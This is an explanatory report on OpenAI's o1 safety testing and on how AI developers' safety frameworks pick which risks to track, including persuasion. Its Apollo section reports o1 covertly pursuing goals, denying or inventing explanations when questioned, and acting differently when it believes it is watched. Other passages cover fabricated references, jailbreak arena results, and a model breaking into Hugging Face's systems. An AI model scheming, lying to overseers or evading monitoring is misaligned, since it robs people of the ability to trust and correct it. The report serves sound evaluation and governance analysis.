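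These faults matter more in an otherwise good model, because a student following a sound procedure may reach the dangerous step with no reason to doubt it. Red teamers also reported that o1-preview was more convincing than GPT-4o in some fields because its answers were more detailed, and OpenAI acknowledged that people might therefore trust its false statements more.

OpenAI's benchmarks would not have revealed this. On a set of short factual questions, o1-preview gave false answers less often than GPT-4o (44% against 61%), although the company had anecdotal reports that the new models made things up more. None of its tests for false statements covered chemistry, and in December OpenAI still listed chemistry as a gap in its testing.

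The scientists also found a couple of dual-use questions that o1-preview answered correctly and GPT-4o had not. This is direct evidence of a new capability, but so few examples do not show how often o1-preview would succeed or how much uplift it would provide.

The model was inconsistent in refusing dual-use requests and some plainly harmful chemistry requests. The assessors judged that the chemistry lapses posed no significant risk because the model could not plan the syntheses anyway. This was reasonable for the model they tested, but a later snapshot or connected tools might remove that limitation. Earlier research had shown GPT-4 carrying out synthesis plans with tools, and the appendix called for more work on how well this would work for dangerous tasks.

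### Where the science testing went

OpenAI kept testing science under its frontier safety framework after it dropped the natural sciences from the red teamers' list. The framework already had a biology programme in September, for which six biology experts had spent a week answering questions about biological threats with the help of an o1-preview model that lacked the usual safety training. All six found the model useful beyond what the internet offered, and two said it gave them information they would not have found online. They also found invented citations and errors in very long procedures. OpenAI published their survey answers but did not compare how well they did with and without the model, so the exercise shows that the experts valued the help but not how much it improved their work.

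In December OpenAI added two more structured exercises, again using models without safety training. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, designed scenarios to test whether o1 could help someone create new chemical or biological threats. They rated 22 of the 34 scenarios as medium risk and 12 as low. The model was good at drawing together published literature, but the specialists found no significant help in designing new threats that would work.

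Nine experts on nuclear and radiological weapons did something similar. They first studied OpenAI's definitions of each risk level and took a 20-question quiz on them. More experts then reviewed any conversation that the first expert had rated high or above. Four of the 42 conversations were initially rated high, and the reviewers lowered all four ratings. The final ratings were 32 low and 10 medium. OpenAI used no classified information and said that this limited what it could assess.

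Shared definitions and second opinions made these ratings easier to compare than the written remarks from September, but the question was narrower. The specialists tested whether the model would help with weapons, while the September scientists had found that missing safety warnings might lead to the injury of someone with no bad intentions. Neither of the December exercises followed up on the missing warnings.

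### The blind comparison with GPT-4o

OpenAI also asked members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside testers, to compare the full o1 with GPT-4o. Each prompt went to both models, and the answers appeared side by side without the models' names. The testers explored whatever risks they thought important, then marked one model as less safe, marked both as equally safe, or chose "unknown".

OpenAI counted only the conversations in which a tester had seen at least one unsafe answer. Testers rated o1 safer in 59.75% of these and GPT-4o safer in 28.48%, and rated the two equal in 11.76%. OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations, but the percentages match 193, 92 and 38 out of 323, the smallest total that gives all three. If that was the total, chance could have moved o1's share by about five percentage points in either direction.

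The selection rule makes sense for comparing the models, because a conversation in which both behave well does not help determine which is safer. But the results do not show how often either model is unsafe. The published percentages would be the same whether the testers found those 323 conversations among 1,000, which would mean unsafe answers were common under their probing, or among 10,000, which would mean they were rare. The ratings are also relative, so an answer rated safer could still be harmful.

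OpenAI wanted the comparison partly to find cases where the new model was worse, which are more informative than the overall score. By default, o1 gave much more detail than GPT-4o, which often gave only generic advice on risky questions. When the request was for dangerous or illegal advice, testers sometimes considered the extra detail less safe. In OpenAI's example, someone asks how to attach a rope for rock climbing. A vague answer might lead the climber to see an instructor, while a detailed one might seem good enough to rely on.

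Some of the comparisons o1 lost to GPT-4o had nothing to do with reasoning. A few of o1's refusals were curt and omitted explanations or sources of help, so testers preferred GPT-4o's longer ones. On some health questions, o1 followed an OpenAI policy against inferring people's traits, even where the trait mattered to the answer. An expert who rated such a response as less safe was disagreeing with the policy more than finding a fault in the model.

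### Attacks on the safeguards

The level of detail also affected the jailbreak results. OpenAI let people attack o1 in an online arena run by the testing company Gray Swan, in three categories: violence, self-harm and malicious code. For the first two, an attack succeeded if OpenAI's automatic content filter gave the answer a score of at least 0.8. For malicious code, Gray Swan's own classifiers determined whether an attack had succeeded.

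| Type of attack | Success against o1 | Success against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 6% | about 3.5% |
| Harmful content from text and images | 5% | about 4% |
| Malicious code | 5% | about 6% |

OpenAI reviewed the data and attributed o1's higher rates for violence and self-harm to the longer, more detailed answers it gave once an attacker had got past a refusal. More of these answers were severe enough to reach the filter's threshold. Attackers may therefore have found o1's refusals no easier to get past than GPT-4o's, but got more harmful answers when they succeeded. This would also explain how o1 could win the blind comparison and do worse in the arena.

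Human testers wrote jailbreaks for the September models, mostly against early snapshots, and OpenAI later replayed them against o1-preview and GPT-4o. o1-preview resisted them better than GPT-4o in most categories. Outside organisations also used programs that kept revising a request until the model complied. o1-preview resisted these attacks 44% of the time and o1-mini only 15%. The automated result is the better guide to a determined attacker, who would adapt to the released model instead of reusing old prompts. Resistance did not rise steadily from one model to the next. On StrongReject, the full o1 scored 0.72, well above GPT-4o but below o1-preview.

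### METR's agent tests

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, tested how well the models work as agents. An agent is a model that uses software to carry out a task in many steps. It needs a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. A model capable of a task may still fail because it writes a command in a form the scaffold does not accept.

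METR had little time to solve such problems. It received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and a later version of o1-preview on 3 September. Its testing period ended on 9 September, six days after it received the last model and three days before OpenAI released the models.

With a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than the best public model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had trouble using tools and reacting to their output but was good at making plans and suggesting corrections. METR adapted the scaffold to these strengths, for example by choosing among several possible actions at each step, and o1-preview then matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also made real progress on two of the seven AI research tasks. Because a small amount of work had raised the score so much, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, METR could not confidently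 set an upper limit on what the models could do.

The same thing happened when METR tested the full o1, using an earlier snapshot than the one OpenAI released. With a tailored scaffold, the model performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR judged that about 70% of its remaining failures were likely spurious, caused by something like misuse of a tool rather than a real limit on the model's ability. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats it had used in training. The model also worked out the hidden rules of an unfamiliar environment by experiment, a reasoning task that METR had seen no public model solve.

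Suppose an agent fails 50 tasks out of 100, and 35 of those failures (70%) are spurious. If the tool problems were fixed, its score would rise from 50% to 85% if it then passed all 35 tasks, but only to about 62% if it passed a third of them. The agent would still fail some tasks for other reasons, so 85% is the extreme case, but the test doesn't show where in that range its real ability lies.

In a joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes, also described faults in how a pre-release version of o1 called tools and formatted its output. Their staff ran trial tasks, read the results, adjusted the prompts and the scaffold, and ran the full tests, then repeated the process because some faults remained. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% within ten attempts, and the best earlier model solved 35%. But on the UK institute's easier cybersecurity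 tasks, o1 solved 79% and the best earlier model solved 90%. The institutes said that a version better adapted to tools might do better on many of the tests, and they expected users to find ways to improve on their results.

### Apollo Research's tests for covert behaviour

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception, tested whether the models could scheme, which it defined as covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of their developers or users. It placed each model in a fictional workplace, gave it a goal, and let it discover that the people in charge wanted something else. The model could then adopt their goal, openly keep pursuing its original one, or pretend to comply while still pursuing the original.

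After testing o1-preview, Apollo concluded that it had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming. The full o1 schemed in some runs. When told to pursue its goal at all costs, it acted covertly in 2% to 19% of runs, depending on the test, while GPT-4o never did in the same three tests. When the instructions only stated the goal, o1's rate was 6% or lower. When Apollo asked o1 about its actions, it nearly always denied them or made up an explanation. In a separate set of scenarios, o1 behaved differently in 37% of cases depending on whether it believed it was being evaluated, an early sign of a problem that became more serious with later models.

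Apollo designed the scenarios so that scheming was the best way to reach the goal. The percentages therefore show that o1 could scheme under pressure, but they don't predict how often it would in ordinary use. The lower rates without the forceful instructions come closer to measuring its tendency to scheme, though those scenarios still contained the same conflict.

Apollo thought such behaviour was unlikely to lead to catastrophe because o1 did not seem capable enough as an agent, though Apollo had not designed its tests to assess this directly. METR's results weaken that reassurance, because o1's apparent weakness is poor evidence if most of its failures as an agent were likely spurious. Apollo recommended monitoring the model's chain of thought in high-stakes uses, such as automated AI research.

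Apollo could not see o1's chain of thought and had to ask the model for short summaries of its reasoning, which may not have been accurate. OpenAI could read the chain of thought itself, and used GPT-4o to look for signs of deception in the reasoning and answers for about 100,000 artificial prompts. This monitor flagged 0.79% of o1-preview's responses and 0.17% of o1's. In nearly half of the flagged o1-preview responses, the model made up information it appeared to know was false, typically references to articles or websites it could not look up. OpenAI reported no case of o1 deceiving a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request. The monitor had been 92% accurate on a small set of examples, so it may have missed some deceptive responses. The prompts were also much tamer than Apollo's scenarios, which may explain why the two sets of results differ so much.

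### Late changes to the models

Most of the testing used versions that OpenAI later changed. The company ran several of its own tests on both a nearly finished version of o1-preview and the final one, and comparing the results shows how much a late change can matter.

| Test | Nearly finished o1-preview | Final o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in laboratory procedures | 73.1% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 26.7% | 43.0% |
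| Hacking challenges, professional level | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Fixing real software faults | 28.4% | 41.4% |

OpenAI decided that the gains did not change the model's risk ratings. Still, a tester with only the nearly finished version would have underestimated the final model's ability to fix software by 13 percentage points.

The full o1 also changed late. Two weeks after its release, OpenAI (2024) added a note to the web version of the card saying that outside red teamers had tested a nearly final snapshot rather than the released model. After that snapshot, the company had improved how well o1 followed instructions and kept to required formats. It called these improvements incremental and decided that the earlier results still applied. On 17 December, before adding the note, it had launched another improved o1, which the card did not cover.

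Better formatting probably mattered little for the scientists' findings. It may have mattered a good deal for METR's, because a model that fails by misusing tools could become a much better agent just by keeping to the right format. OpenAI did not publish a repeat of METR's tests on the released model, so readers cannot tell from the cards how much it mattered.

Short access to a model weakens negative findings more than positive ones. The scientists needed only a few good examples to show that o1-preview could answer questions GPT-4o could not, and Apollo needed only some covert runs to show that o1 could act covertly. A failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially after only a few days of elicitation. OpenAI likewise described its own tests as a lower bound on the risks, and added that people who used a model for weeks or months might be affected in ways its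 studies had not captured.

OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to release only models whose risk, after safeguards, it rated medium or below. It rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and autonomous action. A lower bound on a model's capabilities cannot prove that the model is below a risk threshold, so the staff who set the ratings had to judge how much more o1 might do with better elicitation. METR had told them that it could not say how much more o1 might do as an agent.

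## How developers decide which capabilities to track, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI took the four areas in which it rated o1 from a list it had drawn up a year earlier. A developer that lists a capability sets thresholds for it, builds tests and runs them on every major model. The developer may still study unlisted capabilities, but it has not publicly promised to do so or to act on what it finds.

### OpenAI's first list

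OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. It defined a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people. It would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each area, before and after adding safeguards. The ratings after safeguards determined whether it could release the model.

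OpenAI defined the persuasion levels by comparison with human persuaders. A low-rated model could be as persuasive as a poor article, a medium-rated one as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person, and a high-rated one as someone who changes opinion across a country. A critical-rated model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, whereas a model could produce anything up to its level at almost no cost.

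Besides politics, OpenAI's category covered deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or secrets. A sample scorecard listed possible tests of whether a model could increase donations to charity, get employees to type their passwords into a fake website, or win a laboratory's approval for subtly dangerous research proposals. The tests were illustrative, and OpenAI had not run them.

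OpenAI also wrote that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It assigned its Preparedness team to look for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified. The team would follow new research, watch for misuse and argue for new categories in a monthly report. A Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company would assess each proposal, the company's leaders would decide, and the board could overrule them.

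The sample scorecard included a row for unknown unknowns, rated low. Nobody can rate a risk they have not identified, so the rating could at most reflect how hard the team had looked. But the process made particular people responsible for looking and gave them a regular occasion to report.

### The five criteria of April 2025

OpenAI replaced this list in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the new version, the company tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

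- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable route by which the capability could cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of about 2021.
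- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair it.

Three categories met all five criteria. OpenAI set two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
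|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
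| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated Critical needs safeguards during development as well as before release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases such a model without comparable protection, but OpenAI must say so publicly, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival.

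OpenAI puts capabilities that fail the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm into Research Categories. It studies these and tries to develop better tests, but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. The first five were long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI had tracked nuclear threats since 2023, and moved them because it could not study them fully without classified information. So a capability can leave the tracked list because a company cannot test it properly, even if it is just as dangerous as before.

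The revision also changed the role of expert testers, who now check whether a model has crossed a threshold that OpenAI has already defined. Every covered model first goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may be near a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can order a "deep dive", which may include expert red teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. OpenAI can still pay people to explore freely, as it did for o1, but the framework does not require it.

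The separate search for unknown unknowns disappeared. Instead, OpenAI promised to review the tracked categories periodically, or when it learned significant new information.

### Does persuasion meet the criteria?

OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked list and did not make it a Research Category. It explained that the framework covers a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI did not assess persuasion against each criterion, but the criteria are clear enough for others to attempt that assessment.

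Persuasion meets the plausibility criterion, which only requires that a route to severe harm exist. OpenAI warned in 2023 that highly persuasive models could affect elections, extract secrets and help somebody control a state. Extracting a secret can take as little as deceiving one employee into handing over a password. Causing harm through public opinion takes more steps, because many voters, officials or soldiers must act on what they have been told before anybody is hurt.

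Whether persuasion can be measured depends on how closely a test must match the harm. Researchers can show people a model's arguments and record how far their opinions move, and OpenAI had rated o1 medium for persuasion four months before it dropped the category. But a small shift in a survey is weak evidence that a model could help someone steal an election. Biology tests have a similar weakness, since answering questions about a weapon is much easier than making one. The bigger difference between persuasion and biology may be practical, because the most direct tests of persuasion need human participants and OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep pace with more frequent releases. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for dropping persuasion.

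Severity is the hardest criterion for persuasion to meet. A rigged election could do a country great damage without killing anybody or causing a loss that anyone could calculate. Fraud losses are easier to calculate, but a scam that took $1,000 from each victim would need 200 million victims to cause $200 billion of damage. Yet OpenAI used the same financial threshold in 2023, when it did track persuasion. Its threshold for human harm changed from "many individuals" to thousands of people. That made the definition more precise, but it hardly explains why persuasion qualified before the change and not after, and OpenAI cited no new evidence that the risk was smaller.

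Propaganda and fraud are not new, but the fourth criterion also takes account of scale, cost and who is responsible. A million half-hour conversations would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working full time for a year. A government could have paid for that in 2021 but a lone fraudster could not, so the capability is new for small groups.

The remaining requirement is that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Influence campaigns usually take weeks or months, which gives journalists, rivals and the authorities time to expose them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought this was the only criterion that could technically exclude persuasion. But he argued that people might be unable to stop the harm once it began, because the model would have persuaded them not to.

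His argument works best for a model far more persuasive than any human, because people find out about ordinary scams and change their minds. But OpenAI applied a looser standard to AI self-improvement, which it tracked because the risk was "potentially irremediable", even though it conceded that the consequences were hard to predict. By that standard, a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests would also qualify for tracking.

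On a strict reading of OpenAI's criteria, persuasion probably fails on severity and irremediable harm. That is a reasonable argument for not tracking it, but a much weaker one for leaving it out of the Research Categories, which OpenAI created for capabilities that fail the criteria.

Parts of the old persuasion category survive in two of OpenAI's definitions. Long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, and undermining safeguards includes deception. Both definitions concern what a model might do on its own initiative or during a longer attack, and neither covers a person who uses a model to change what the public believes.

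### OpenAI's substitutes and the objections to them

OpenAI replaced the tests with other measures. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, forbids using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse, including covert influence operations. It continued to study how its models persuade people and how people form relationships with them. It also supported technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of AI-made content, because it believed that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions.

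A good argument for this approach is that the harm from an influence operation depends on its accounts, audience and timing as well as the quality of its writing. A test before release measures only the writing, while investigators who watch real accounts can see the whole operation. But they can see only what happens on OpenAI's own services, after the model is in use. They also can't warn the company in advance that its next model is much more persuasive than the last one, as the 2023 ratings were meant to do.

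Mowshowitz accepted that society and other teams at OpenAI should deal with moderate persuasion risks. But he objected that no social response could cope with a model at the old Critical level, and that a preparedness framework should track risks long before they become serious. He also regretted the loss of the low and medium levels, which had helped outsiders follow a model's progress. OpenAI said those levels had not affected its decisions in practice. But readers could learn from o1's medium rating that its persuasive writing was about as effective as typical human writing, which they could not have learned from a statement that the model was below High.

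His broader complaint was that OpenAI now defends only against dangers it can describe in detail. He argued that the 2023 framework counted unknown unknowns as a threat, whereas under the new one OpenAI revises its list once they become known. This is fair criticism of the text, although OpenAI never published results showing whether its 2023 search for unknown unknowns found any.

Other critics were more concerned about the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" and said it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. If so, returning persuasion to the tracked list would guarantee tests for it, but not any particular level of protection.

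### Google's different answer

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company built on its research into how AI systems manipulate people. When Axios asked how Google would limit the danger, a representative said the company had developed a new set of tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

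Google organises its framework around critical capability levels. To set one, it identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe harm more likely. Google calls this level exploratory and expects that it may change a lot.

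Like OpenAI, Google writes that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society can defend itself. But it uses these points to decide how strictly to protect the model from theft, not whether to test for the capability. Its approach shows that a company can track a slow-moving risk without treating it as equal to a biological weapon. The drawback is a vaguer threshold, because Google does not specify publicly how large a change in belief would count as substantial.

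In April 2026 Google added two tracked capability levels for harms that are "significant" but less than severe. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. A model reaches the other when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. These levels are lower thresholds within Google's system, unlike OpenAI's tracked categories, which are whole areas of testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments of the critical and tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

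The new levels partly address Mowshowitz's complaint about waiting too long, but Google did not create one for manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review published by Frontier Risk and written by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the earlier warning but criticised the definitions. According to the review, Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm, or which tests would show that a model can evade oversight. The reviewer also found little about who can block a release or when outside experts must take part.

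Google treats reasoning and scientific understanding as abilities that apply across its risk areas, so neither has its own threshold. Its testers should therefore notice better reasoning through its effects in areas such as cyberattacks or AI research. If the improvement mainly affects something outside the listed areas, the framework has no threshold to compare it with.

### Anthropic's policy and the EU Code

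Anthropic began with stricter rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The April version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, and Risk Reports with provision for outside review. It has notes on the old safety levels in an appendix.

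Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called flexibility the main principle of the new design and wrote that the change broke promises people had relied on. Flexibility could help with new capabilities, since a report can cover a danger that has no set threshold, but it also makes a danger easier to leave out. When OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, Mowshowitz noted that no other company's similar framework included it.

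EU rules now determine some of these choices. The AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a developer can show that it meets them by signing a Code of Practice. The Code names four risks that signatories must assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks from their models.

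The Code's idea of harm is also broader than OpenAI's. A sample framework that METR (2025) wrote for a hypothetical developer defines the relevant risks as large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society at large". A deceptive election campaign could therefore count even if nobody died.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Code and a California law. It covers harms from a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. This financial threshold is more than a hundred times lower than the one in the 2025 framework. The risks it lists are the four named in the Code, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) said at the same time that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

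This restored manipulation as a category, as regulators required, but did not bring back a threshold. OpenAI set three tiers of capability for each of the other risks and none for manipulation, so researchers still had no scale for measuring how persuasive its next model would be. OpenAI called its approach "exploratory" and repeated that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release.

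### What sets off a new assessment

A list only helps if developers test models against it at the right times. Their documents set different triggers.

| Document | What triggers a fresh assessment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubles or there is a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Every frontier model planned for release, a much more capable agent, a major change in how people can use a model, or an update with unexpectedly large gains |
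| Google, 2026 | The first release of a new frontier model, or a later version whose new abilities could undermine the earlier safety judgement |
| OpenAI's framework for the EU Code, 2026 | A material change in capability or use, a serious incident, and a check every six months on whether the report on its most capable models needs updating |

Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the methods. If a developer uses 1.5 times as much computing and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute triples. Staff can apply this trigger before they know what the model can do. But OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so developers who measure only computing power may miss an important change.

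After each round of post-training, Google compares model versions by their size, origin, the kinds of data they handle and their scores on general benchmarks. It may add short versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Google also reviews its framework at least once a year, as OpenAI does with the document it wrote for the Code.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it wrote one for Claude Opus 4.6. This condition is harder to apply when a new model improves sharply in one area and barely changes in others than when it is better at everything.

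Suppose a developer updates a model for customer service, and the new version becomes much better at persuading hesitant people, while its scores in science, programming and general knowledge stay the same. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff might treat this as a minor update, and even a full assessment would cover only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Google has tests for manipulation, but its staff might decide from the unchanged general benchmark scores that the new version doesn't need them. Under the Code, a material change in capability should lead to a new assessment, but someone would first have to notice the change.

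In all three cases, discovery could depend on a tester who talks to the model without a fixed checklist, or on reports of harm after release.

### Risks that no framework covers

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they quoted the relevant text from each company's framework and suggested improvements. Part of the assessment covered how far the companies commit to open-ended red teaming for risks that nobody has yet identified.

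Most companies scored near zero on that part. They concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks and defined no process for detecting new threats. The median score for identifying risks of all kinds was also low, at 16%. A company that combined its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 47%. Overall, Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

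These percentages measure written commitments, as the researchers acknowledge. A company may do less than it promises, or more, as OpenAI did when it had outside testers explore o1 freely. The scores also involve judgement. The researchers worked at SaferAI and took their standard from an earlier proposal whose lead author is one of them, so another group might have weighted the criteria differently. But the near-zero result doesn't depend much on weighting, because the researchers found that most of the frameworks had no process for detecting new threats. The study appeared before Google and Anthropic revised their frameworks in 2026.

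The California law may discourage companies from promising such an open-ended search. A large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. An open-ended search is hard to define and never finished, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to leave it out of the framework, even if staff carry one out.

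In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026), Andrew Maynard offers a broader explanation of why some risks stay off the lists. He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He concluded that a risk tends to remain in a company's own framework if it passes four filters: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Risks that do not pass may become "orphan risks", which matter to society but get less attention than they deserve.

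Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company chooses to track and the ones regulators choose for it. His main example is persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in April 2025 and which returned in May 2026 as harmful manipulation. He found little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between, but the law had changed. He also points out that OpenAI's substitutes in the meantime had no published thresholds or responses fixed in advance, and left no public record of how its thinking developed.

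OpenAI's two documents support his argument well, because the one it wrote voluntarily omits a risk that appears in the one the law required. The evidence that measurability and severity matter is also strong, because OpenAI openly uses both as criteria. Concern about losing ground to competitors is harder to demonstrate from public documents, since no company is likely to list it as a reason. Protecting against biological misuse also puts developers at a disadvantage, as Anthropic's filters on biology research show, but they track that risk anyway.

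Google's case is less clear. It put harmful manipulation in its own framework, but after the final Code listed the risk, and it uses one document where OpenAI has two. Its earlier research on manipulation suggests a real interest in the problem. We can't tell from the framework alone whether Google would have added the category without the Code.

Maynard suggests treating risk as a threat to something people value, instead of counting only deaths and financial losses. This would include harms to trust or democratic choice that OpenAI's severity criterion excludes. But the list of risks would then be too long for a developer to give each one the thresholds, experts and safeguards it gives to biological weapons. A possible compromise, along the lines of Google's lower tier and OpenAI's Research Categories, is to watch more risks and keep the most demanding tests for a few.

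### The rewrite announced in August 2026

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models were outgrowing the thresholds as well. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, it told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was doing so because models were approaching or reaching critical levels it had mostly defined in 2023. Another unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the company said the changes were more than a reaction to that.

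OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", which included structured safety arguments for training. In November it described a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI had therefore changed much of its practice before it published new rules. The reasons Axios reported concerned thresholds and safeguards, and gave no sign that persuasion would return to the list.

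OpenAI kept using the old levels in the meantime. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had also committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

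OpenAI paused some of its training in August and kept a significant number of Astra and cyber projects on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. It may have judged that its new protections and the restriction to vetted customers were enough for GPT-6 Cyber. But the 2025 framework has no Critical standard that outsiders could use to check that judgement.

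## Measuring persuasion and manipulation, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Google made opposite decisions about tracking persuasion. The most direct tests of persuasion need human participants, usually thousands of them, which is a practical problem for any developer that wants to run them before release.

### Why persuasion is hard to test before release

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that a benchmark of a model's text alone cannot show how well the model manipulates, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view. Having a second model play the person is cheaper than recruiting participants, but the results may differ. When the Google DeepMind team instructed a model to manipulate simulated participants, 64.5% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% with real participants. The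 researchers think the rates differed because real and simulated participants behaved differently in conversation, though the researchers were also free to push the model harder when no real person would read its replies.

Researchers also cannot cause the harm they want to predict. For example, no ethics committee would approve a trial in which a model tried to talk pensioners out of their savings. Studies therefore use small stakes, such as a one-dollar bonus, and tell participants the truth afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues treat small effects on individuals as a possible sign of larger effects on society, but their experiments cannot confirm the link.

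Detecting small differences also requires large samples. Suppose the current model persuades a share *p*₁ of the people who disagree with it, and the new model persuades *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² people for each model. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% takes about 1,250 people per model, and a rise from 25% to 27% takes about 7,500.

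Persuasion studies are slow. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and the researchers contacted participants again in September to find out whether the effects had lasted. By comparison, METR had two weeks to test the first o1 models.

### How OpenAI tested o1

OpenAI avoided most of this cost in 2024 by using four quicker tests, which it described in the o1-preview system card. Two used human raters and two were games between models.

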